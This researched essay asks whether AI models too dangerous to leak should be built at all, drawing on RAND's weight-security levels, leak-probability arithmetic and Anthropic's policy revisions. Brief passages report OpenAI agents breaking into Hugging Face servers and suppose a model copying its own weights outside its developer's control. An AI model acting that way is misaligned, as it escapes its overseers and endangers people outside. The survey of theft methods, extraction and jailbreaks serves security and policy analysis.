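# Should AI models that would be catastrophic if leaked be built at all?

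## What it means for an AI model's weights to leak

Large AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are stored as files of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of these files and enough computers can run the model without the company that made it. For most models, a stolen copy would be a commercial loss, but some models could help their users do enormous harm. Some people argue that developers should not build such a model at all, because a leak would be catastrophic and companies should expect their security to fail sooner or later. Others reply that building it can be acceptable if the developer keeps the model inside systems it controls (containment) and gives access to vetted users before expanding to others (staged access).

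Most of the worry is about three capabilities. A model skilled at cyberattack could find and exploit flaws in the software that hospitals, banks and power grids run on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, says that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in their operations. A model with deep knowledge of biology and chemistry could help an untrained person make a weapon, and several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule this out in their own tests. A model that automates AI research could help whoever holds it build a stronger one.

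### A file of numbers

Today's leading models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, the developer feeds the network an immense quantity of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. The weights come to store what the model has learned. When training is over, the developer has a very long list of weights and a much shorter description of the network's layout, called its architecture.

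Companies seldom disclose how many weights a frontier model has, meaning a model at or near the highest capability of its time. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, estimates that such models take up terabytes. Firmer figures are available for Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in 2026 for anyone to download. Moonshot AI's documentation page, *Kimi K3*, gives 2.8 trillion parameters (for practical purposes, weights), and iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3's open weights are here* puts the download at about 1.56 terabytes. That is roughly four and a half bits per weight, because Moonshot stores the weights in compressed form. The whole model would fit on one consumer hard drive, and a one-gigabit connection running at full speed could transfer it out of a building in about three and a half hours.

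RAND counted the large size of model weights as an advantage for defenders, because terabytes leaving a network are easier to notice and block than an architecture, which an engineer can memorise. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) weakens that assumption. A thief can tolerate very slow decompression, and so can shrink the file much further than a company serving customers would.

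The file is easy to store, but running the model takes much more hardware. The weights have to be loaded into the working memory of specialised chips, and K3 is far too large for any one of them. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked accelerators, iGeeksBlog reports. A company with millions of customers runs many such groups of machines at once and has to keep them reachable online at all hours. The weights of a popular model are therefore stored in many places, all connected at least indirectly to the internet.

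*Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with the RAND study's lead author. Nevo explained that a developer can encrypt weights on disk and in transit, but that nearly all systems then in use had to decrypt them to compute with them, and an intruder can wait for that moment. Chips that keep data encrypted during use were only just arriving. He added that even in the laboratories most serious about security, hundreds of people had access to the weights. They had access because training models, maintaining the infrastructure and studying a model's inner workings all require working with the weights. Practice may have tightened since 2024.

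### From training run to release

A frontier model's weights can be stolen before its training is finished. Pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Weights exist from the first day, and the company saves copies along the way so that it doesn't lose the whole run in a crash. A thief could take any of these copies. 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, reports that hackers broke into Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for other businesses, in October 2026 and accessed incomplete model weights belonging to some customers. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, describes them as partially created models.

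Pre-training produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is awkward to use. Further training, called fine-tuning, turns it into a useful assistant and teaches it to refuse harmful requests. The model's other safeguards are filters on its inputs and outputs, and monitoring of how people use it. A stolen base model has never learned to refuse, but the thief would have to do the fine-tuning, which Bengio and colleagues describe as requiring only moderate computing power but a lot of labour.

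Staff, and sometimes outside evaluators, then test the model for dangerous abilities. Even developers find it hard to predict which capabilities a training run will produce. The company may strongly suspect beforehand that a model will be dangerous, but it can't measure how dangerous until the model exists, and by then the weights can be stolen. Next, the company's own programmers and researchers may use the model before the company sells access to it. Public release puts the weights on more machines at more sites, and usually involves more partners.

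Suppose the test results alarm the company and it never releases the model. Customers then can't misuse it, and the company doesn't have to make the extra copies of the weights that a public service would require. Having fewer copies makes a leak less likely, but the weights could still leak because they are on the company's servers and its staff work with them. Deleting the weights would remove the risk, provided that nobody has already copied them.

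### What counts as a leak

A model's weights leak when anyone the developer did not authorise obtains a copy. An outsider may steal them. In the typical attack that Nevo sketched, the attacker sends an employee a message that runs malicious code on the employee's computer, moves from there to the company's servers, finds the weights and sends them out. An employee or contractor may also leak the weights by misusing legitimate access, which can let them skip most of those steps.

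Weights can also leak through carelessness. Meta's LLaMA model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024 both ended up on the open internet after the companies had shared the weights rather freely with outsiders, as Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris. Neither case involved a break-in, which is probably why RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model while Bengio and colleagues wrote that no theft of weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025.

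News coverage tends to confuse leaks with other events in which the weights stay where they are. One is unauthorised access, in which somebody uses a model without permission while it runs on machines that its owner or host controls. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes a common form called "LLMJacking", in which criminals steal the credentials a business uses to reach a language model and resell the access. Google's incident responders saw fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations. The victim can end this access by revoking the credentials, but an owner cannot revoke access to weights that have leaked.

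Establishing which of the two has happened can take time. Fireworks at first detected no unauthorised access to its customers' models or datasets, according to 林, but confirmed about a month later that intruders had reached both.

Distillation also leaves the original file in place. Someone sends a model many questions, often through ordinary accounts, and trains a second model on the answers. The second model behaves like the original but has different weights. It is usually weaker, though Nevo warned against relying on that, because researchers sometimes use distillation to improve on a model. Distillation can spread a dangerous ability, but the developer can try to detect and block it because the questions have to pass through the developer's own service.

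Model extraction, which falls between distillation and theft, is an attempt to work out a model's actual weights from its answers. Researchers have recovered one layer of OpenAI models this way, through the same interface that customers use. Nevo knew of no case of anyone recovering a whole frontier model, and the experts his team consulted gave views of the task ranging from trivial to mathematically impossible. The best argument that it is impossible is that nobody can reconstruct ten trillion bits of weights from a billion bits of answers. Nevo accepted the principle but doubted that it offers much reassurance, because a usable copy may need only a fraction of the original bits and ChatGPT alone was already producing some 100 billion bits of answers a day. A successful extraction would be a leak in the full sense, even without a break-in.

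Finally, an AI system may act outside the environment its developer meant it to stay in. *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and ran code on 41 of its production servers. An event like this can do serious damage without giving anyone else the agent's weights. The categories would overlap if a system copied its own weights to a machine that outsiders could reach.

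### Why a developer cannot take a leak back

Nevo begins with the money a thief saves. Weights are the product of all the computing power, data and research that went into making them. He cited published estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, not counting talent and infrastructure, and costs have risen since. A thief avoids these costs and pays only to run the finished model, which then cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments).

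The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. When a customer misuses a model on the developer's servers, the developer has a chance to notice and act. For example, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that people had used its model Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and said it had banned and reported accounts engaging in misuse. If those people had run Claude on their own hardware, Anthropic would have had no records to check and no accounts to ban.

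Refusals trained into the model don't last long after a leak either. Someone with the weights can retrain the model on harmful examples, undo its safety training or delete the code that blocks requests. Nevo gave this as one lesson the field learned from the LLaMA leak. Developers have looked for defences that stay with the weights. The most promising one reported by Bengio and colleagues is removing dangerous material from the training data, which can resist harmful retraining ten times better than defences added afterwards. It may also remove some useful abilities, and no one has yet shown that such methods work against real attackers. It only partly answers whether to build these models, because the dispute is about models that have the dangerous abilities.

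Nobody can recall leaked weights. Hosting sites can take down a leaked file, which deters casual users but doesn't remove copies that people have already saved or moved elsewhere. If the developer discovers a flaw in the model, it can fix every copy on its own servers but not the leaked ones.

According to RAND, a thief who has the weights still needs the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. The architecture is hard to keep secret, and the thief may be able to infer it from the weights. Computing power is harder to get. Most hobbyists could not obtain sixty-four accelerators, but a state or a well-funded criminal group could, and cloud companies rent such machines out.

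A stolen model also becomes outdated. Rodriguez asked Nevo whether a theft matters much if a better model will be available in a few months. Nevo said it depends on the worry. In a race between countries, the advantage fades, though it might still amount to years. If the worry is that someone will use the model "to do something terrible", the old model can still do it after a stronger one arrives. That seems right about what the stolen model can do, but the harm the leak adds shrinks once attackers can get the same ability elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones.

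### Two meanings of "loss of control"

"Loss of control" can mean that a developer loses control of its model or that no human controls the model at all, and people discussing leaks can confuse the two. After a leak, the developer can no longer monitor, restrict, correct or withdraw the leaked copies. But the thief, or whoever the thief passed the model to, still directs each copy, and the danger is what those people choose to do with it.

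Bengio and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control scenario" for cases where AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. That could begin on the developer's own servers, without any copy of the weights leaving them. Better security against hackers would not by itself prevent it, and even a perfectly obedient model would be dangerous if malicious people obtained it.

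A thief could still lose control of a stolen model, because someone who has removed the safeguards and runs it without monitoring is poorly placed to notice if it stops following instructions. And if a model escaped by copying itself to outside machines, the developer would lose control of those copies, just as it would after a theft.

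## The argument for not building, premise by premise

The argument against building such a model has four premises and a conclusion:

1. In the wrong hands, the model could cause a catastrophe.
2. Its weights will probably leak while it is still dangerous.
3. Nobody can undo a leak.
4. The model's benefits do not outweigh the expected harm of a leak (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability).
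5. So nobody should create the model.

No single text seems to state the whole argument. Its parts come from people who accept one premise and often reject another. Some of the clearest warnings come from Anthropic, which builds frontier models.

A separate argument for a halt is that AI may be misaligned, meaning it may pursue goals its developers never intended. Both arguments can support the same policy, but they need different evidence. For example, an AI agent's escape from a test environment may be a sign of poor security, but it doesn't show that thieves could have taken the weights.

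### Who holds each premise

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, Anthropic (2023) accepted that "merely possessing" a powerful model can be risky, for example if a thief could use it to help produce weapons of mass destruction. It defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. Anthropic did not think its 2023 models were that dangerous, but it saw a real risk that the next generation would be.

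The firmest supporters of the claim that weights will leak are people who think about security. In 2024, the head of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could misuse AI, gave a talk titled *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that companies will probably build models that need SL5, the top level on RAND's five-step security scale, before they can provide it.

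The bluntest version of the argument is in the comments on *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do?*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. One commenter wanted "state-proof" security for any model that speeds up AI research tenfold. Another, who had worked in formal security, answered that no measures would keep out a state's top-priority operation for two years, "short of just not creating the target".

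That comes close to the conclusion, but the second commenter did not recommend it. They thought trying to persuade the leading companies was futile, because the necessary security would "basically shut them down" and leave the field to whoever did without it. They leaned towards preparing for the aftermath of a theft, but doubted that companies would do even that, since it would mean admitting that their defences would probably fail.

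Hardly anyone seems to dispute that a leak is permanent. The premise about benefits is much more contested, and few people defend it by citing leaks alone. Anthropic rejected it from the start. Its 2023 policy aimed to make dangerous models safe to use, because the company thought the most capable models would probably also be the most beneficial and might help prevent catastrophes.

Showing that a leaked model *could* cause a catastrophe is also not enough to establish the premise. If a model has a 50% chance of leaking, one leak in ten leads to a catastrophe, and the catastrophe costs $500 billion, the expected loss is $25 billion. The developer of a widely used model could plausibly claim benefits on that scale, so the premise can fail for catastrophes at the low end of Anthropic's definition. The premise is much stronger for a model that could help make a weapon deadlier than any past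 pandemic. A sum in dollars leaves out who gains and who loses. The developer and its customers receive most of the benefits, while most victims of a leak would be people who never agreed to the risk.

### The chance of at least one leak

Even good security leaves some chance of a leak, and the overall chance grows with the number of developers that hold dangerous models. Suppose each of *n* developers has the same chance *p* of leaking its weights over some period, and the risks are independent. The chance that none of them leaks is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The same formula works for one developer over *n* periods.

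In the comments under *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do?*, the first commenter used "state-proof" to mean that a Chinese attempt to steal the weights would fail 80 to 90% of the time over two years, even if it ranked among the three most prioritised cyberattacks of the year. That puts p at 10 to 20%. The commenter borrowed RAND's description of an operation in this class as roughly the work of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, with a budget of up to $1 billion.

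If five such developers each have an 80 to 90% chance of keeping their weights secure for two years, the chance that at least one loses them is between 41% (1 − 0.9^5) and 67% (1 − 0.8^5). The commenter offered 80 to 90% as a target rather than a measurement of any company's security, and the sceptic in the exchange thought it was out of reach. The 41 to 67% risk therefore assumes that all five companies achieve security that none is known to have.

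The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence.

| Assumption | If p is 10% | If p is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Five developers, independent risks | 41% | 67% |
| Five developers, half of each one's risk from a shared supplier | 28% | 50% |
| Five developers that always leak together | 10% | 20% |
| Three developers attacked, two left alone | 27% | 49% |

Developers share suppliers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both do much of their work on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and that friendly hackers got into Anthropic's Slack through flaws in third-party software. Suppose p is 20%, and half of it comes from a supplier whose failure would expose all five companies at once. The chance of at least one leak falls from 67% to 50%, because leaks tend to happen together, but the chance that all five leak rises from about 0.03% to 10%. If the original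 20% didn't include the supplier's 10% risk, adding it would raise the chance of at least one leak from 67% to about 71%.

A shared attacker complicates the calculation in other ways. A state can't give all five companies the attention it gives its top three operations at the same time. But its hackers can use what they learned at one company against another. If they want only one copy of a model, they can also choose the company with the weakest security. More than one state may be trying.

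The example is also limited because the thief is a state. A government that steals a powerful model has good reason to keep it from everyone else. Whether the model has fallen into the wrong hands depends on what the government does with it and how well it guards it. A 67% chance of theft means a 67% chance of a terrorist holding the weights only if the state loses or shares them every time.

### Never, not yet, or only together

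The premises can support three different conclusions.

The strictest conclusion is that nobody should ever build the model. This follows only if security will stay inadequate for as long as the model is dangerous, or if the possible harm is so great that even a small chance of a leak is too much. According to Zvi, Moonshot AI said it deliberately kept the offensive cyber skills of its Kimi K3.1 Pro below what it could have produced. Moonshot publishes its weights, so p is 1 for its models, and it can keep a dangerous ability from people who would misuse it only by leaving that ability out. Moonshot still built the model, and it plans to raise the cyber ability of its open models step by step.

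A weaker conclusion is that a developer should wait until its security is adequate. Whether this differs from never building depends on what "adequate" means. Companies may be able to keep out ordinary criminals. But if adequate security means stopping a billion-dollar state operation, and the LessWrong sceptic is right that no working company could do that, the developer would never build.

The last possibility is to build only under an international agreement. An agreement could reduce the number of developers, which lowers n. It could also lower p, because countries and companies inside a credible safety regime would not have to guard their weights against one another, a point Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mentions in passing. They would still have to guard against outsiders and cheating.

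### Anthropic's promise to pause

For more than two years, Anthropic had a policy that came close to "not yet". The 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Anthropic had to have each level's security measures in place before it trained a model of that level. ASL-3 was the first level at which a model could substantially raise the risk of catastrophe. Its security measures had to make it unlikely that criminals and other non-state attackers could steal the weights, and impossible for states to do so without significant expense. In announcing the policy, Anthropic acknowledged that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models got ahead of its protections.

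The promise always had an exception. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, trace it to a clause in the original policy that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, made the exception much wider by letting Anthropic lower its protections if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. But the headline promise stayed the same, and as late as May 2025 Anthropic still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safety and security.

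Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections it already had. It moved stronger security against theft, roughly RAND's SL4, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, and said it could not commit to following them on its own.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. One is when it has a significant lead with a "highly capable" model and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. The other is when all its competitors with such models can make that argument and Anthropic can't. Williams and Freund explain that "highly capable" covers models able to replace or dramatically speed up large, top-tier research teams in fields that matter to international security. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would not necessarily qualify.

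The company's main reason was competition. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) added that governments had moved slowly and that its danger thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. It also pointed out that RAND had called SL5 "currently not possible" and said it would likely require help from the national security community.

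Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to deceive itself. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would trigger expensive protections or even a pause.

Critics saw the change as a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi wrote that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" in favour of arguments it found reasonable itself, and that it had already changed requirements when they became inconvenient. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, replied to this kind of complaint in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had said it might do so if rivals didn't follow, but he conceded that people could easily have taken the policy as a binding promise.

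Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, and still think it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also regret losing the signal a pause would have sent. Governments would notice if a leading company stopped work because it could not make a model safe, but a report in which the company admits a high risk and justifies going ahead will get much less attention. Williams and Freund had never thought a pause likely, though, and they came to prefer an honest policy to one the company would not have followed.

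Anthropic rewrote the policy before it reached the higher levels, so nobody knows whether the company would have kept its word. But the episode suggests that a single company will struggle to hold to "not yet" in a race. The promise was manageable while the required security was within reach, and Anthropic changed it after foreseeing a standard it couldn't meet alone.

### A rival will build it anyway

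The most common objection to the whole argument is that if one company refuses to build a dangerous model, another will build it, perhaps with worse security, and the world will be no safer. This was also Anthropic's reason for dropping the pause.

The arithmetic partly supports this. If one of five equally secure developers drops out, the chance of at least one theft over two years falls from 41–67% to 34–59%. That reduction of seven or eight percentage points could disappear if the developer that drops out had better security than the rest. By contrast, *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, advises a hypothetical responsible developer, Magma, to increase its models' capabilities aggressively at first, partly because stronger systems would help it with safety work, while preparing extreme security. Someone who expects weights to leak will doubt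 that the security would be ready in time.

The objection is weakest when applied to the leading company. Until a rival catches up, the leader's copy is the only one to steal, and a thief could use it to skip years of work. Anthropic seems to accept this, since a clear lead is one of the two situations in which it still promises to delay. How long a leader could delay the danger by holding back depends on how far behind its rivals are.

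There is also a moral reply. In a footnote to its first policy in 2023, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic risk from other companies' language models would not excuse one from its own. The company now puts more weight on the total risk from all developers. Both positions are defensible. Someone who cares only about total risk will build whenever a rival would have built something worse, but that excuse won't be sufficient for someone who thinks a company is responsible for what it creates.

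The most direct reply is to stop the rivals as well. *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter signed in July 2026 by about 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies, warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to control them. It said every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down together.

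Zvi stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and he thought this was why so many people could sign it. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes how much the signatories disagreed. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

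Two months later, Amodei (2026) did ask for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside every frontier company; common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries; and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same.

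Neither the letter nor the essay endorses the argument from leaks. Amodei's two stated reasons for changing his mind, AI's growing role in building its successors and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, both concern humans losing control of AI systems. He also made clear that companies would keep training models. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei does call in the essay for stronger protection against theft, along with limits on chip exports, but as a way to keep China from overtaking the United States.

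A slowdown could reduce the danger from leaks if companies used the time to improve their security, but only if they slowed the development of dangerous models and not just their release. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk backed Amodei but thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. That would limit misuse by customers, but thieves could still steal the most dangerous weights from company servers.

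Governments have so far shown limited interest in a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The United States and China have since taken the smaller step of arranging to report AI incidents to each other.

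In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry set the terms at all. He agrees that a commercial race makes the worst outcomes more likely, but notes that Amodei's company was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He also denies that the race is inevitable, because regulation changes what is profitable. If he is right, "a rival will build it anyway" is true under the current rules but could stop being true if they changed.

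Amodei has since moved some way towards legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI systems could improve themselves. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. For the argument about leaks, the gap in this promise is that Anthropic would judge its own safety. Zvi replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by racing to set a good example, Anthropic also encourages everyone else to race.

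### The danger will fade as defences improve

A model that can break into today's software may be much less dangerous once developers have fixed the flaws it exploits. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it might later move a model to a lower safety level if defences against biological or cyber threats advanced. Altman similarly said that companies might have to slow down to give society time "to harden" against new capabilities, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026).

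If a model stays dangerous for only a short time, a leak matters only if it happens within that time. For the five developers discussed earlier, shortening the dangerous period from two years to one lowers the chance of at least one theft while the weights are still dangerous from 41–67% to 23–43%, assuming the risk is spread evenly over time. The objection therefore weakens the leak premise but does not refute it.

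It also supports "not yet" more strongly than "never". If defences are going to improve, a developer can wait for that before building the model. Someone who wants to build now has to argue that defenders need the model itself to prepare, which may well be true of finding flaws in software. Waiting also works better for some dangers than for others. A company can patch its software in days, but a country may need years to build protection against new pathogens. Each new generation of models may also bring abilities that nobody has prepared for, which would restart the dangerous period.

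### The extra harm may be small

The premise about benefits depends on marginal harm, which is the harm a leak adds to what attackers could already do. A published model may already give them nearly the same help.

Anthropic used a version of this reasoning in May 2025, when it decided that its ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders. Its main biological scenario involved many people using an unguarded model, and it thought they were more likely to get one through a jailbreak (prompting that gets a model past its safeguards) than through theft. It also argued that the few employees capable of stealing the weights made little difference to the overall risk.

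The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disagreed in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*. He argued that thieves may want a model for its commercial value, and that a model stolen for that reason could spread widely and reach people who want to make weapons. A less careful developer could also obtain a model that can speed up AI research. He added that the same security has to protect every model up to the next threshold, including ones much more capable than the first to need it.

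Greenblatt's reply seems right about the leading models, because nothing equivalent is available elsewhere. The objection is much stronger for a company that trails the field, but it becomes dangerous if every company relies on it. Each could truthfully say that its model adds little to the risk from the others, while together they make the world much more dangerous. In 2023 Anthropic tried to prevent this by comparing the risk from its own models with what people could do using search engines and textbooks, leaving out other companies' models. Williams and Freund point out that if Anthropic had kept its promise to pause and then used the exception for reckless rivals, it would have had a motive to claim that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't.

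### Nobody can know a model's abilities before training it

A rule against creating catastrophic models is hard to follow if a developer can't tell beforehand which models those will be.

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic tried to avoid this problem by testing models during training and stopping before they became too dangerous. It originally planned a sixfold safety buffer between the models it had tested and the next threshold. In 2024 it dropped the fixed number because the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. Even if training stops early, a thief who obtains leaked weights can continue it. Anthropic partly accounted for this by counting a model as ASL-3 if further work costing less than 1% as much as its original training would make it dangerous.

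Even after a model is trained, testing may not establish how dangerous it is. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the results are in.

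A developer can't measure how dangerous a model is before it exists, so a permanent ban on building dangerous models could also forbid a great many harmless ones. This is a serious problem for a permanent ban, but a less serious one for a rule that only delays building until security is good enough. The developer can examine its own security before training and decide how dangerous a model it could safely hold. If the next training run might produce something more dangerous than that, the developer can improve its security first. It will sometimes pay for protection that the finished model doesn't need.

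## Expert analysis of what protection requires and where companies stand

How likely a dangerous model's weights are to leak depends on who would try to steal them and how well the developer could protect them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, the 2024 study in which RAND introduced its five security levels, is still the standard reference on both. It describes how thieves could get the weights, which attackers could use each method, and what a company would have to do to stop them. It doesn't estimate how likely any company is to lose its weights.

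### How RAND built its scale

The researchers interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Twelve were information security specialists, half from national security jobs in government and half from industry. The rest were insider threat specialists and AI experts who used to work at frontier companies.

The researchers compiled 38 methods of attack, or attack vectors, from the interviews and published sources. Many are ordinary hacking, such as guessing a password or tricking an employee into revealing one. An attacker can also compromise a supplier, bribe or blackmail an employee, or get an agent hired. The physical methods range from planting a small device to an armed break-in. Five methods are specific to AI, including distillation and model extraction.

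RAND generally included an attack method only if someone had already used it successfully against a real system. It made exceptions for some AI-specific attacks that most of the experts who commented considered new but likely, and for a few state techniques that several experts vouched for without public evidence.

The study sorts attackers into five classes according to their resources and skill, and each security level is the protection needed against one class.

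| Attacker class | Who it includes | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists, and more experienced hackers who attack at random | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | SL2 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers, who can run more than 100 a year | SL4 |
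| OC5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first | SL5 |

The experts then rated how feasible each method was for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A score roughly represents the chance that a single operation using that method would succeed against an average technology company with basic security. It also reflects whether the attacker would be willing to try, given the cost and the risk. An attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, because a real theft usually takes several attacks in sequence.

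Most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods. They gave their own estimates first, criticised the researchers' drafts, and then argued about the scores in workshops. The published scores are a rough centre of opinion rather than a calculated average. The researchers overruled an expert only when documented attacks contradicted what the expert said.

A defence against an attack method belongs to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for that method. Eight of the 38 methods scored 1 for the three weaker classes of attacker but above 1 for states. A company worried only about criminals could reasonably ignore those eight, but its weights would then be exposed if a state tried to steal them.

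### The five levels

A company can meet much of SL1 by using modern cloud services and standard security products sensibly. Staff log in with more than a password, the company controls who can access sensitive files, and new employees receive basic security training. RAND considers this enough to stop only the most trivial attackers.

SL2 consists mostly of good industry practice, applied without gaps. A company at SL2 keeps its weights on servers, never on employees' laptops, tracks every copy, and logs sensitive actions. Outside reviewers test its defences. SL2 isn't designed to stop insiders, who are one of the biggest remaining risks at this level.

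At SL3, the company has to assume the attacker may already be inside. Authorised staff work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and the most sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. An elite outside team studies the company's designs and code, then tries to break in, sometimes acting as a disloyal employee. The company also has to check its whole supply chain, including air conditioners.

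At SL4, the company no longer trusts software and general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. Physical devices limit how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored, and special chips keep the weights encrypted during use. The company vets its investors and sometimes tests its employees' integrity. It has to put leak prevention ahead of its other goals, so it gives up much more convenience and efficiency than at the lower levels.

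SL5 requires the weights to be kept on a network with no outside connection, except when the model is serving customers. Everyone who goes near the machines must be supervised, and the protection must match what the US government requires for its most sensitive intelligence. Staff can't plug in an outside device to fix an important failure, even if the system stays down as a result.

SL5 was out of reach in 2024, and reaching it would not guarantee a company's security. RAND defines an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the strongest states.

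At each level, protection has to cover every route to the weights. Excellent protection against hacking doesn't compensate for an employee who takes a bribe, or for a forgotten copy on a less secure server.

### One method in five pairs of hands

The defenses a company needs against software flaws depend on the attacker's resources. An amateur can exploit a flaw that the software's maker has already fixed if the company hasn't installed the update. Regular updates prevent most of these attacks. Professional opportunists are quicker to exploit a company's delays, so SL2 calls for more frequent updates, continuous checking and rewards for outsiders who report flaws.

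Software updates don't protect against a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about or hasn't fixed. RAND advises any company aiming for SL3 to assume that criminal groups may have one. The company therefore needs two independent layers of security, so that an attacker can't reach the weights with a single flaw.

Leading states have many zero-days, along with other techniques that may be years ahead of public knowledge. SL4 therefore requires four independent layers and a security team that can find zero-days itself. Defending against a state's top-priority operations requires eight layers, and the isolated network leaves far fewer programs that an attacker can reach from outside.

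The price of an attack can be misleading. In RAND's example, an analyst estimates that a flaw allowing an attacker to take over the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop. That might deter a small group. But a state that keeps a stock of such flaws has already paid for them and can use the same one in several operations, though each use risks exposing it.

### How much weight the estimates can bear

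The experts largely agreed about weak attackers and low security levels. They disagreed most about states, the attackers that matter most to the argument against building. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop anyone. Others claimed that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some insisted the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

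The study therefore gives firm guidance on keeping out criminals but much weaker guidance on keeping out states. A company that claimed to have reached SL4 would be claiming to have taken measures that some experts consider sufficient, but that might never have been shown to stop a determined state.

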